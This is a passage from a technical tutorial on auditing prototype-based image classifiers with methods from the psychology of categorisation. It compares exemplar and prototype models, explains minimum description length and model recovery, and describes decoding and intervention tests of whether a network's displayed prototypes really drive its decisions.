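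Myung, Pitt and Navarro (2007) tested Smith and Minda's objection in *Does response scaling cause the generalized context model to mimic a prototype model?* They estimated how flexible the GCM was with and without $\gamma$, and how well it and the prototype model could imitate each other in two published experimental designs, one of them Smith and Minda's. They found that $\gamma$ can make the GCM more complex, but that the added complexity doesn't necessarily let it imitate a prototype model. The models were easy to tell apart in both designs with a criterion that accounts for complexity.

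### Minimum description length

That criterion was minimum description length, which penalizes a model for all the results it could have fitted but didn't see. It comes from data compression, where a good model is one that allows a short description of the data. For data $x$, the version that Myung, Navarro and Pitt (2006), in *Model Selection by Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, explain is

$$-\ln f(x \mid \hat\theta_x) \; + \; \ln \sum_y f(y \mid \hat\theta_y)$$

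The first term measures misfit. It is small when the model, with its best parameters $\hat\theta_x$, gives the observed data a high probability. The second term penalizes complexity. To compute it, we fit the model as well as possible to each set of results $y$ that the experiment could have produced, then add up the probabilities it gives them. We choose the model with the lowest sum of the two terms.

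For ten coin tosses, a model that fixes the probability of heads at 0.5 has nothing to adjust, so its probabilities for the 11 possible numbers of heads add up to 1, and its penalty is $\ln 1 = 0$. A model with an adjustable probability of heads fits every result at least as well. When it is refitted to each result, the probabilities of the 11 results add up to about 4.66, so its penalty is $\ln 4.66 \approx 1.54$.

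If the coin lands heads seven times, the adjustable model has the lower misfit (1.32 against 2.14), but its penalty raises its total to 2.86, so the fair-coin model has the lower total. With nine heads, the adjustable model has the lower total (2.49 against 4.63) because its better fit outweighs the penalty.

Simpler criteria, such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), penalize a model only for its number of parameters, which can lead to badly wrong choices. In *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, Myung, Pitt and colleagues compared two models of how people combine sight and sound. The models had the same number of parameters, but one could produce roughly 6,000 times as many distinguishable patterns as the other. With small samples, AIC picked the more flexible model for 51% of the data sets that the simpler model had generated, while minimum description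 length never did.

The exemplar and prototype models are much closer in complexity. Without $\gamma$, the GCM can produce only about 1.8 times as many distinguishable patterns as the prototype model. The table shows how often each criterion identified the model that generated the data.

| Data from | Sample size | AIC correct | Minimum description length correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar model | 20 | 98% | 96% |
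| Prototype model | 20 | 85% | 93% |
| Exemplar model | 150 | 99% | 99% |
| Prototype model | 150 | 99% | 99% |

AIC is biased towards the exemplar model when samples are small, but the choice of criterion makes little difference when they are large. These results come from a task with six dimensions and no response scaling, so an auditor shouldn't expect the same accuracy in other settings.

The sum over all possible results in minimum description length can be infinite, and it depends on when the experimenter plans to stop collecting data. For a model with many parameters and thousands of images, it may also require too much computation. The usual substitute is testing on held-out images. The two methods are related because, under certain conditions and with enough data, the model that compresses the data best also makes the smallest total error when predicting each observation from the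 previous ones.

### Model recovery

Smith and Minda also checked whether their analysis could identify the right model when they knew the answer. They simulated 500 learners who used prototypes and 500 who used exemplars, gave each one 56 trials, and fitted both models to all of them. On average, the right model fit better in both groups. The prototype model fit the simulated prototype users better by 0.07, close to its advantage of 0.065 among real students early in the first experiment.

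This was good evidence that their analysis could distinguish those two models. It couldn't settle the later dispute, because none of the simulated learners used exemplars with response scaling. A recovery test only shows whether an analysis can distinguish the models included in the test, so an auditor needs to simulate data from every serious candidate.

Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004), in *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, recommend a similar technique called landscaping, in which each model generates data and the researcher checks how well the other model fits them. An auditor can do this before testing the real network. The auditor generates outputs for the planned test images from each model, using plausible parameter values, then runs the complete analysis on each artificial data set. If the analysis often favors the exemplar model when the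 prototype model generated the outputs, the auditor needs different images. Adding photographs like the item of length 6, on which the models disagree most, will usually help more than adding typical ones.

Both models may also be wrong. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* reports that the two models' fits tend to rise and fall together. Both fit badly when someone is guessing and improve as the person learns. A good fit for the exemplar model may therefore show only that the person has learned the task.

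*From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, a study of concept learning in autistic adolescents, shuffles each participant's responses 10,000 times and refits the exemplar and prototype models each time. A model counts as the participant's strategy only if it fits the real responses better than the other model does and better than it fits the shuffled responses.

An image audit needs a harder baseline than outputs shuffled across all images, which any competent classifier will beat by giving sparrows high sparrow scores. The auditor could instead shuffle outputs only among images with the same correct label. To beat that baseline, a model has to account for the network's greater confidence about some sparrows than others.

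### Averages that describe nobody

Researchers often pooled participants' responses before fitting the models, which reduced noise but could also change which model fit better. According to Smith and Minda, pooling hides good prototype fits because individual habits cancel out, leaving a smoother pattern that suits the exemplar model.

The same can happen with networks. Suppose one training run produces a network that identifies a species by its head alone, and a second produces one that uses the wing alone. For a photograph with the right head and the wrong wing, the first network gives the species a probability of 1 and the second gives it 0. The average of 0.5 suggests a network that weighs heads and wings equally, although neither network does. Averaging over classes has the same drawback if a network recognizes some species by a single mark and others by their overall appearance.

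Fitting every network and class separately creates the opposite problem. Each fit has less data and its own parameters, so it can more easily fit noise. As a compromise, Navarro suggests pooling only learners whose responses follow a similar pattern. He used minimum description length to sort 16 of Smith and Minda's students into three groups.

The tutorial by Myung and colleagues demonstrates such grouping on six learning curves, each from a different category task. Treating all six curves as different gave the lowest misfit. But compared with treating three of them as the same, which leaves four groups, it lowered the misfit by only 79 units and raised the complexity penalty by 106, so the four-group version had the better combined score. An auditor could use the same calculation to decide which training runs or classes to pool.

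### When the subject is a network

Fitting is in some ways much easier with a network than with people. In Smith and Minda's experiments, each participant classified each word only four times in a stretch of training, so every observed proportion was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A network outputs its exact probabilities for an image in a single run, and the auditor can test as many images as are available. Fatigue and changes of strategy don't affect its outputs during testing.

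Exact probabilities can mislead an auditor who converts them into simulated trials to use psychologists' software. Suppose that a network gives an image a probability of 0.80, one model predicts 0.78 and another predicts 0.77. Both predictions are close, and the difference between them is trivial. But if the auditor simulates 10,000 trials, the data will favour the first model by odds of more than a million to one, because the odds depend on the number of trials, which the auditor chose arbitrarily. Penalties for complexity won't help much, because the misfit grows in proportion to the number of trials while the usual penalty grows only with its logarithm.

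A better measure is how much of the variation in the network's outputs each model predicts on held-out images. A second network of the same design, from another training run, is a useful benchmark because it shows how consistent the outputs are across runs. If the exemplar model predicted 60% of the variation, the prototype model 55% and the second network 90%, the better of the two models would still fall 30 percentage points short of the benchmark.

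The other difficulty is that trained networks give many probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999999 are almost the same number, so a measure of misfit based on probabilities ignores the difference. Yet they correspond to leads of 9.2 and 13.8 between the top two logits. Fitting the leads keeps this information, and it makes the role of $\gamma$ plain. For the exemplar model,

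$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \gamma\,(\ln S_A - \ln S_B)$$

and for the exponential prototype model the same quantity is $c\,(d_B - d_A)$, where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the distances to the two prototypes. In a network with a softmax output, the left-hand side is the difference between two logits, which the auditor can read directly. On a graph of the network's leads against $\ln S_A - \ln S_B$, $\gamma$ is just the slope of a straight line. It adjusts the network's overall confidence, and the models have to compete on which images get larger leads than others.

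A three-point error counts the same on a lead of 40 as on a lead of two, but it could change the label only on the smaller lead. The auditor should therefore report results for images with small leads separately.

An auditor can test the explanation that a part-prototype network displays by fitting one more candidate, an exemplar model whose only exemplars are the training photographs that supplied the prototype vectors (at most ten per species in ProtoPNet). The auditor fits this model in an independent feature space, then refits it many times, each time using the same number of randomly chosen training photographs of each species instead. If the prototypes' source photographs predict the network's leads on new photographs better than nearly all of the random sets, the choice of cases matters to the outputs. If they do no better than the random sets, other training photographs of the same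 species would have served equally well as the network's stated reasons for its classifications.

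## Different mechanisms with the same outputs, and what internal activity adds

Model fitting can show which formula best predicts a network's outputs, but different mechanisms can follow the same formula. In 1990, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that this undermines the debate over exemplars and abstraction. If a summary of a category is rich enough, a person's behaviour can't show whether they store that summary or remember every example.

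Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, explains that a summary rich enough to record which features occur together, and not just how common each one is, can produce the effects that psychologists usually credit to exemplars. This is because an exemplar is a pattern of features that occurred together.

### A summary that behaves like stored examples

Suppose a category has two members, a large red shape and a small blue one. One learner stores both shapes and multiplies similarity by 0.3 for each feature that differs. A large red shape has a summed similarity to the stored shapes of 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, and a small red shape has 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.60.

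A second learner stores only tallies, not the shapes themselves: two members, one red, one blue, one large, one small, one both red and large, and one both blue and small. To score a new shape, it adds 0.09 for each member of the category, 0.21 for each member of the same colour, 0.21 for each member of the same size, and 0.49 for each member that matches on both. The large red shape scores 0.18 + 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.49 = 1.09. The small red shape scores 0.18 + 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.60. The two learners give the same output for every possible shape.

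This works for any number of two-valued features. If $s$ is the similarity factor for a mismatch and $n$ is the number of features, multiplying out the exemplar formula gives

$$\sum_{a \in A} s_{ia} = \sum_{T} s^{\,n-|T|}\,(1-s)^{|T|}\, N_T(i)$$

Here $T$ ranges over every set of features, including the empty set, $|T|$ is the number of features in $T$, and $N_T(i)$ is the number of category members that match item $i$ on every feature in $T$. A learner with only tallies would therefore give the cards 1110 and 1010 from the 5-4 categories probabilities of 0.71 and 0.85, the same as the exemplar model.

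The tallies are inefficient, since four two-valued features require 81 per category to replace four or five cards. The tallies for complete combinations also amount to a list of the cards, so an exemplar theorist could fairly object that this "summary" is exemplar memory under another name. The theory that people store a single average still gets the order of those two cards wrong.

Barsalou also mentions more compact summaries, such as those produced by a neural network's hidden units or by statistical methods that compress many features into a few dimensions. A single dimension in such a summary may represent one especially striking exemplar. An image classifier's features could work the same way, which would make it hard to say whether the network had stored the example or summarized it.

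### A prototype classifier that is also a linear one

A classifier with a single prototype per class has an even simpler substitute. Suppose it compares an input $x$ with two prototypes, $p_A$ and $p_B$, by squared distance. The squared distance from $p_A$ is

$$\|x - p_A\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\,p_A \cdot x + \|p_A\|^2$$

and the one from $p_B$ has the same form. The term $\|x\|^2$ appears in both, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

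$$\|x - p_B\|^2 - \|x - p_A\|^2 = 2\,(p_A - p_B)\cdot x + \|p_B\|^2 - \|p_A\|^2$$

The right-hand side multiplies each entry of $x$ by a fixed weight and adds a constant, as an ordinary linear classifier does. An engineer could calculate the weights and the constant, delete both prototypes, and get the same label for every input. If the classifier uses the similarity $\exp(-c\,d^2)$, the probabilities also stay the same, because they depend only on this difference. With more than two classes, $\|x\|^2$ cancels in the softmax in the same way.

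The outputs don't even determine where the prototypes are. Suppose $p_A$ is (2, 3) and $p_B$ is (6, 1). An input at (3, 2) has squared distances of 2 and 10 from them, a difference of 8. If both prototypes move far along the direction of the class boundary, to (7, 13) and (11, 11), the squared distances become 137 and 145, but the difference is still 8. The difference is also unchanged for every other input, so someone who saw only the outputs couldn't tell whether the prototypes were typical birds or points that resemble no bird.

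This proof applies to the special case that Li and colleagues describe, where each class has one prototype and an image gets the label of the nearest one. That network makes the same decisions as a linear classifier in its latent space. The proof doesn't apply to ProtoPNet, which has ten prototype vectors per species, keeps only the best match among 49 latent patches, and takes a logarithm. No linear formula in the latent patches can reproduce that computation, although some other mechanism without prototypes might.

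### Exemplar predictions from connection strengths

A model with a different mechanism can also substitute for the GCM. Several earlier accounts of how people might carry out the GCM's calculations add a new unit to memory for each new example. In *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, Ashby and Rosedahl (2017) instead propose a model in which the number of units stays fixed and learning changes only the strength of the connections between them.

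The model has a large array of sensory units. Each responds most strongly to one preferred item and less strongly to items further away, according to the GCM's own similarity function. Every sensory unit connects to two output units, A and B, which represent cells in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The model then works as follows:

1. The learner sees a training item $a$. The sensory unit that prefers item $k$ responds with strength $s_{ka}$, the similarity between $k$ and $a$.
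2. If the learner correctly answers "A", the connection from each sensory unit to output unit A grows in proportion to that sensory unit's response.
3. After many such trials, the connection from unit $k$ to output unit A has the strength $v_{kA} = \eta \sum_{a \in A} n_a\, s_{ka}$, where $n_a$ is the number of correct answers to item $a$ and $\eta$ is a constant.
4. When item $k$ appears in a test, the sensory unit that prefers it responds with strength 1, more than any other. The model uses only this unit's connections, so the two output units receive $v_{kA}$ and $v_{kB}$.
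5. Each output unit takes the logarithm of what it receives and adds random noise, and the larger result decides the answer. With the right kind of noise, the probability of answering "A" is $v_{kA}/(v_{kA}+v_{kB})$.

When every item has had the same number of correct answers, this is exactly the GCM's formula. In the made-up example from earlier, category A has items of length 1, 2, 3 and 10, category B has items of length 7, 8 and 9, and $c = 1$. Each correct answer to length 3 adds 0.37 to the strength of the connection between A and the sensory unit that prefers length 4. A correct answer to length 2 adds 0.14, one to length 1 adds 0.05, and one to length 10 adds 0.002. After one correct answer to every item, the unit's connection to A has a strength of 0.56 and its connection to B has a strength of 0.07. The probability of classifying length 4 as A is then 0.88, the same as in the GCM.

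The value 0.56 doesn't show which lengths contributed to it. But across all the sensory units, the connections to A form a curve with one hump around lengths 1 to 3 and another at 10. The model therefore keeps information about its training items but has no separate record of any of them.

Statisticians call this curve a kernel density estimate. They estimate how often a category produces each length by placing a small bump, called a kernel, over every observed example and adding up the bumps. Ashby and a colleague proved in 1995 that exemplar models are equivalent to classifiers that estimate each category this way. The new model relies on the fact that the same function can serve as the kernel, the measure of similarity in an exemplar model and the response of a sensory neuron.

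Exact equivalence requires five further assumptions:

- Wrong answers don't change any connections.
- After a correct answer, only connections to the output unit that produced it change.
- All connections start close to zero.
- The learning signal has the same strength after every correct answer.
- The noise follows a double exponential distribution.

Ashby and Rosedahl admit that some of these assumptions are biologically unreasonable, so they simulated a more realistic version that kept only the one about starting strengths, and compared it with the exact version on four sets of categories. The squared correlation between the two versions' predictions was 0.999, 0.998, 0.981 and 0.955. When they fitted the GCM to the realistic version's responses, the squared correlation was at least 0.98 for every set. They conclude that it is "probably fruitless" to compare the fits of exemplar theory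 and the model of striatal learning on which theirs is based.

Their case for the striatal model rests on other evidence. In tasks that require people to combine several dimensions, delaying feedback by 2.5 seconds or more prevents almost all learning, which fits what is known about the timing of changes in striatal connections. Most studies have also found that people with amnesia can learn categories normally, though a few found impairments. In one study, a patient who had no explicit memory of the first day's session performed slightly better than a healthy participant at the start of the second day.

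An image classifier is unlikely to work exactly like this model, which needs a sensory unit for every distinguishable item. With 128 latent dimensions and only ten distinguishable values on each, that would be $10^{128}$ units. The proof still matters to an auditor because it shows that a perfect fit for the GCM doesn't imply that the network looks up stored examples.

### Two descriptions of an ordinary network

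Ordinary neural networks also have a description that sounds like exemplar theory. The simplest case is a linear classifier whose weights start at zero. Each training step adds some multiple of the training images to the weights, so the final weights are a sum $\sum_i a_i x_i$, where $a_i$ is the total multiple of training image $x_i$. The output for a new image $x$ is therefore

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i \,(x_i \cdot x)$$

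This is a kernel machine, a classifier that adds up a new input's similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by its own coefficient. Similarity here is the dot product $x_i \cdot x$. The classifier can run without the training images, because its weights alone give the same result.

Pedro Domingos extended this idea to deep networks in 2020. If training proceeds by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error, the final output is

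$$f(x) = f_0(x) - \int \sum_i L'_i \,\big(\nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x_i)\big)\, dt$$

Here $f_0(x)$ is the output before training, and the integral covers all of training. $L'_i$ is the rate at which the error on training image $i$ changes with the network's output for it. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how much the output for $x$ would change if each weight changed slightly. The dot product of two gradients is large when the two images depend on the same weights in the same way, so it measures their similarity. Domingos concluded that deep networks effectively memorize their training data and classify new inputs by similarity to it.

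That conclusion needs some caution, because a standard kernel machine gives each training example a fixed weight, while in this formula the weights also depend on the new input. The proof also assumes infinitely small training steps, so it is only approximate for real training. In 2023, Brian Bell and colleagues derived an exact version for steps of ordinary size. Neither version shows that a network stores exemplars in the psychologists' sense, because calculating the similarities requires a record of how the network's weights changed during training, which the finished network doesn't contain.

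The same networks can also look like prototype models. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho kept training networks that already classified all their training images correctly. In 2020, they reported that the features in the last layer before the output gather ever more tightly around the average for their class. The averages become equally far apart, and the output layer's weights line up with them, so the network ends up choosing the class with the nearest average. The researchers called this neural collapse and found it in three types of network on seven standard image collections.

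Their training sets had classes of equal size. Cong Fang and colleagues found in 2021 that when some classes are much rarer than others, the output weights for the rare classes can merge. In 2022, Like Hui, Mikhail Belkin and Preetum Nakkiran argued that the collapse happens on training images and generally doesn't extend to new ones. Even so, an ordinary network can come close to a prototype model without anyone building prototypes into it. So if an auditor finds that class averages predict a network's outputs well, that is no reason to think its designers' prototypes are responsible.

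### Looking for the models in brain activity

Exemplar and prototype models can reach the same answer in different ways, so some psychologists began to look for those differences in the brain. They compared brain activity with an intermediate quantity from each model, an item's total similarity to everything the model has stored from both categories. Mack, Preston and Love (2013) call this quantity "representational match" in *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*.

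The made-up categories show why internal activity is useful. Both models would almost certainly put lengths 2 and 4 in category A, but they differ in which length is the better match.

| Length | Probability of A, prototype model | Probability of A, exemplar model | Match, prototype model | Match, exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.63 |

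Length 4 has the higher match in the prototype model because it is category A's average. In the exemplar model, length 2 has the higher match because it was a training item with close neighbours on both sides.

Mack and colleagues taught 20 people the 5-4 categories by showing them each of the nine training objects 20 times with feedback. The participants then classified those nine objects and seven new ones 18 times each in a brain scanner, without feedback. The exemplar and prototype models both predicted the responses well, and only one participant's responses favoured either model.

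The researchers then trained a statistical model, called a decoder, to predict the representational match of the exemplar and prototype models from patterns of activity across the whole brain. They tested it on data they had not used to train it. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the exemplar model's values and 0.46 with the prototype model's. For individual participants, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. By this measure, brain activity fit the exemplar model better in 13 people, the prototype model better in one, and neither better in the other six.

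The exemplar model's values are more complex, so the method might have favoured it regardless of what people had stored. To check, Mack and colleagues simulated the activity of 5,000 voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. In each simulation, 5% of the voxels followed one of the models and the rest contained only noise.

| Simulated activity | Mutual information with exemplar model | Mutual information with prototype model |
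|---|---|---|
| Exemplar voxels | 3.06 | 0.07 |
| Prototype voxels | 0.01 | 2.76 |

The method picked the right model by a wide margin, and the results were similar when the researchers varied the share of informative voxels from 1% to 25%.

The simulations didn't include Ashby and Rosedahl's later model, which would be hard to rule out. Its two output units receive a combined signal of $v_{kA} + v_{kB}$, which is proportional to the exemplar model's representational match. A brain that had only adjusted its connections could therefore produce the signal that Mack and colleagues found. Their results are good evidence against the brain using a single average per category in this task, but they don't show that it keeps a separate record of each example.

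The researchers say that one study can't settle the debate and that their conclusion depends on the task and the models they compared. The 5-4 categories also encourage people to memorize individual items, so it isn't surprising that most participants seemed to.

### Both signals in the same brain

*Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* used categories that favoured prototypes more. People learned two species of cartoon animal that varied in eight features, and every training animal differed from its species' prototype in two of them. They studied labelled animals without having to respond, which the researchers hoped would also encourage memory for individual animals. The researchers analysed data from 29 people in six brain regions chosen in advance.

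During the learning phase, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus followed similarity to the prototypes, while activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex followed summed similarity to the training animals. The evidence was stronger for the exemplar regions, where the exemplar signal was significantly larger than the prototype signal. In the prototype regions, the difference between the two signals was not significant.

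In the final test, only the prototype signals remained. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that participants had stopped seeing labelled examples and that they relied on whatever knowledge was strongest by then. The prototype model had fit participants' responses better throughout, so an analysis of responses alone would probably have missed the exemplar signals.

The locations of these signals are less certain than their existence. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* also found both kinds of signal, but in a task with a single category, hippocampal activity followed the exemplar model and not the prototype model. The different task could explain this, or the two signals may be difficult to separate when the models' predictions overlap.

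Because of that overlap, the researchers in the cartoon-animal study had to exclude five people whose data couldn't separate the models. For three of them, the two models' values were correlated above 0.9, and for the other two, the exemplar model's values barely changed from trial to trial. All five had apparently ignored most of the animals' features.

### Reading a network's activations

A scanner measures blood flow in cubes of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. In a network, an auditor can read every activation exactly, at every layer, for as many photographs as necessary. The method of Mack and colleagues then becomes:

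1. Fit the exemplar, prototype and cluster models to the network's outputs, and use the fitted parameters to calculate each model's representational match for a set of new photographs.
2. Check how strongly the models' values correlate across those photographs. If the correlation is high, replace some photographs with ones on which the models differ.
3. At each layer, train a decoder on some of the photographs to predict each model's values from the activations.
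4. Test the decoders on the remaining photographs.
5. Repeat the analysis on an ordinary classifier trained on the same images and on an untrained network of the same design.

The second step is easier for an auditor than it was for the psychologists, who had to discard participants after the experiment. The auditor can calculate the correlation before running the test and keep changing the photographs until it is low.

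The comparison networks in the last step are necessary because a decoder can find quantities that the network never calculates. The linear-classifier proof gives an example. The difference between an input's squared distances from any two points is a linear function of the input, so a linear decoder that reads a layer's features can reproduce it perfectly. The decoder does this equally well for two stored prototypes, two training photographs that the network never uses, or two random points. Success with the stored prototypes is therefore little evidence that the network calculates their distances, unless the decoder does worse with arbitrary points.

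Mack and colleagues also compared brain activity with the exemplar model without using a decoder. For each pair of objects, they measured how different the brain's activity patterns were and compared this difference with the distance between the objects in the model. When the distances included the model's attention weights, they matched activity in several regions, including the lateral occipital cortex, which helps people recognize objects. When the distances gave every feature equal weight, they matched activity only in the primary visual cortex.

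An auditor can do the same with pairs of photographs at each layer, to see where the network begins to emphasize the features that separate the classes. But this tests attention more than memory, because an exemplar model and a prototype model with the same attention weights give the same distances between photographs, regardless of what each has stored.

The significance of a match also depends on the type of network. A ProtoPNet has a layer of similarity scores for its prototype vectors, so activations there are certain to match a model built from those vectors. The analysis is more useful for a system that displays similar training images next to an ordinary classifier's decision. If activations in some layer tracked similarity to the displayed images more closely than similarity to equally typical images from the same class, that would be a reason to take the explanation more seriously.

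Different layers may also support different theories, much as different brain regions did. Early layers preserve many details of individual photographs, while neural collapse tends to remove such details from the last layer, at least for training images. An auditor might therefore conclude that the network uses examples if they looked only at an early layer, but averages if they looked only at the last.

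Even when measurements are precise, we still need to ask how strong a match is. With 10,000 photographs, a correlation of 0.03 between an activation and a model's values would be statistically significant but would account for less than 0.1% of the variation.

Even a very strong match is only a correlation. The activity of a unit that responds to bright lighting could rise with similarity to a stored sparrow because the photographs most like that sparrow are also brightly lit. A developer could also attach a layer of prototypes to an ordinary classifier that chooses labels without using the layer. The layer's activity would perfectly match a model built from those prototypes, but deleting the layer wouldn't change any decisions.

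## Removing and altering prototype vectors to test their effect

An intervention is a deliberate change to part of a network, such as deleting a layer to check whether any decisions change. An auditor can copy a network, change one prototype vector in the copy and give both versions the same photograph. Nothing else differs, so the change must have caused any difference in the output. Psychologists can't remove one sparrow from someone's memory and repeat a question, and even if they could, the person might remember their first answer. The closest they can get is to teach different items to different people, who also differ in many other ways.

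Developers seldom run such tests. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers on prototype methods in medical imaging. Only 26 offered explanations based on parts or cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

### Changing one similarity score

The simplest intervention sets one prototype's similarity score to zero. In ProtoPNet, the auditor can calculate the result by hand, because the change subtracts that prototype's contribution from each class's logit. If the prototype has a negative weight for a rival class, zeroing its score also raises the rival's logit, so the auditor should record the predicted class's lead over the rival as well as its logit.

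Setting a prototype's score to zero can exaggerate its importance, because hardly any bird photograph would produce a score that low. Suppose a prototype has a weight of 1 and scores about 3 on photographs of its own species, about 1 on photographs of other species, and 3.2 on the photograph being tested. Setting the score to zero removes 3.2 points, but almost any bird photograph would have contributed about 1 of those points.

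The usual alternative is to replace the score with an average. Using the average over all 200 species, which is about 1, removes 2.2 points, roughly what the match contributes to distinguishing this species from others. Using the average over the prototype's own species, which is 3, removes only 0.2 points, which is how much better this photograph matches than a typical member of the species. An auditor who reports that "removing the prototype had little effect" needs to specify the replacement value.

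### Prototypes that back each other up

Removing prototypes one at a time can hide their effect if several do the same job. Suppose a network that chooses only between "sparrow" and "finch" gives "sparrow" a lead of 2.0. Two near-duplicate prototypes of sparrow heads contribute 1.5 each, and everything else contributes a total of −1.0. Removing either prototype still leaves "sparrow" ahead by 0.5, and the prediction changes to "finch" only when both are removed.

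| Prototypes removed | Lead | Probability of sparrow | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.88 | Sparrow |
| Either one | 0.5 | 0.62 | Sparrow |
| Both | −1.0 | 0.27 | Finch |

An auditor who removes each prototype separately and looks only at the label would conclude that neither matters. Yet removing both reverses the decision.

The word "cause" can mean three things here. A contributing cause changes the lead, a necessary cause is one whose removal would change the label, and a sufficient cause guarantees the label whatever the other scores are. Each sparrow head is a contributing cause, but neither is necessary by itself. The pair is necessary, but it is not sufficient, because the label would still change if the contribution of everything else fell from −1.0 to −4.0.

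*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two practical tests for explanations that list important components. Comprehensiveness requires that removing the listed components cause a large drop in performance, and sufficiency requires that removing the unlisted ones cause almost no drop. An explanation that lists only one of the sparrow heads fails the comprehensiveness test because removing that head doesn't change the label, but it passes the sufficiency test because the lead is still 1.5 when only that head contributes.

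To find redundant prototypes, an auditor has to remove them in groups. A network with 2,000 prototypes has 1,999,000 pairs and far more groups of three or more, but the auditor doesn't have to search them all if the final layer is linear. For each rival class, the auditor ranks the prototypes by how much they contribute to the predicted class's lead over that rival, then removes them, starting with the largest contributor, until the lead is gone. The rival that requires the fewest removals gives the smallest group that can change the label.

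In the earlier woodpecker example, the top-scoring species stays ahead without the points from its head and wing prototypes. Also removing the third listed prototype would put the red-cockaded woodpecker ahead, if none of the three prototypes has a weight for that species.

Removing enough prototypes will change almost any decision, so the auditor should compare the result with the effect of removing random groups of the same size. Comparisons between networks are harder to interpret. *Beyond Patches* (2025) measures faithfulness by how far accuracy falls when the few most important concepts are removed. This score tended to be higher for networks with fewer prototypes, and on bird photographs it rose from 4.9% to 55.6% when the researchers added a module that concentrates decisions on a few concepts. A network may therefore score low even if it uses all its prototypes, because each decision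 draws on many overlapping ones.

### When do the listed similarities guarantee the label?

Removing a group of prototypes can show that the group is necessary for a label, but showing that a set of prototype scores is sufficient requires showing that every image with those scores gets the same label. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) check sufficiency by calculation in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's latent representation such that any other image for which they hold must get the same label.

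They illustrate the problem with a classifier for two kinds of penguin:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, photograph 1 | Score, photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Photograph 1 gets 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network labels it a royal penguin. Its best match is the royal beak, and a short explanation would list only that. Photograph 2 has the same best match with the same score, but the network labels it an emperor penguin, by 137 points to 115.

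One method for finding a sufficient explanation lists prototypes from highest score to lowest. After each addition, it assumes that the unlisted scores could be anything from zero to the lowest listed score, and checks whether the label holds in the worst case. For photograph 1, if only the royal beak is listed, every other score could be as high as 8, and royal could lose 216 to 120. Adding the emperor neck patch, which scores 3, limits the remaining scores to 3, and royal then wins 95 to 81 in the worst case.

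The sufficient explanation therefore includes a similarity to the wrong species, which shows that a similarity can be part of a sufficient explanation without contributing to the label. The emperor neck patch counts against the label, but because it is the second-best match, its score limits how much evidence for an emperor penguin the network could have detected elsewhere.

Other methods use the positions of the prototypes. If a latent patch is 1 unit from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 units from another, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from the second. Under ProtoPNet's formula, the patch's score for the second prototype is then between about 0.03 and 0.06, so nobody has to list that score.

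Real networks need much longer explanations than the penguin example. Soria, Chihani and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven image collections. When they added prototypes in order of their scores, the average explanation needed more than ten prototypes in every collection except handwritten digits, where it needed 8.8. Explanations for bird photographs needed 239 on average (217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones), while those for car photographs needed 25.

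The number also varies greatly between designs. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, extended the calculation to networks that measure similarity by angles, probability distributions or PIP-Net's detectors. On the bird photographs, the same method gave these averages:

| Network | How it measures similarity | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Distance | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | Distance, scaled by each prototype's spread | 95 |
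| ProtoPool | Distance, relative to the rest of the image | 67 |
| TesNet | Angle | 58 |
| PIP-Net | Strength of a detector's response | 18 |

PIP-Net's short explanations list about four prototypes for the predicted species, but even this design, the most compact here, needs several times as many to guarantee the label. Its advantage is much smaller on flowers and pets, where it needs 135 and 131 prototypes with this method.

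Soria, Chihani and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations of the original ProtoPNet kind are misleading for the networks they tested. That conclusion is fair if a user assumes that the listed prototypes are enough to determine the decision. But the calculation lets each unlisted score vary separately, even in combinations that no photograph could produce. Fewer prototypes might be enough to guarantee the label for all photographs of real birds, so a list of 239 doesn't mean that a decision has 239 important causes.

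### Moving and replacing a prototype vector

Setting a prototype's score to zero tests whether the network uses that prototype, but not whether it matters which case the prototype came from. The auditor can test this by moving the prototype vector in small steps and recording the score and the lead after each step. If the stored case matters, the lead should shrink as the vector moves away from the photograph's matching patch.

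The size of the effect depends heavily on where the vector starts. In ProtoPNet, increasing the squared distance from 0.02 to 0.30 lowers the score by 2.46, while an equal increase from 1.00 to 1.28 lowers it by only 0.12. A prototype that is already a poor match may seem unimportant wherever the auditor moves it. Moving a prototype can also switch its best match from the head to the wing, because ProtoPNet keeps only the best of the 49 scores. The auditor can detect this switch by recording which latent patch gives the best score.

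A more drastic test replaces the vector with random numbers. The replacement should have the same length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), because length affects distances and dot-product scores. If the decisions stay the same, the original vector's content did not affect them.

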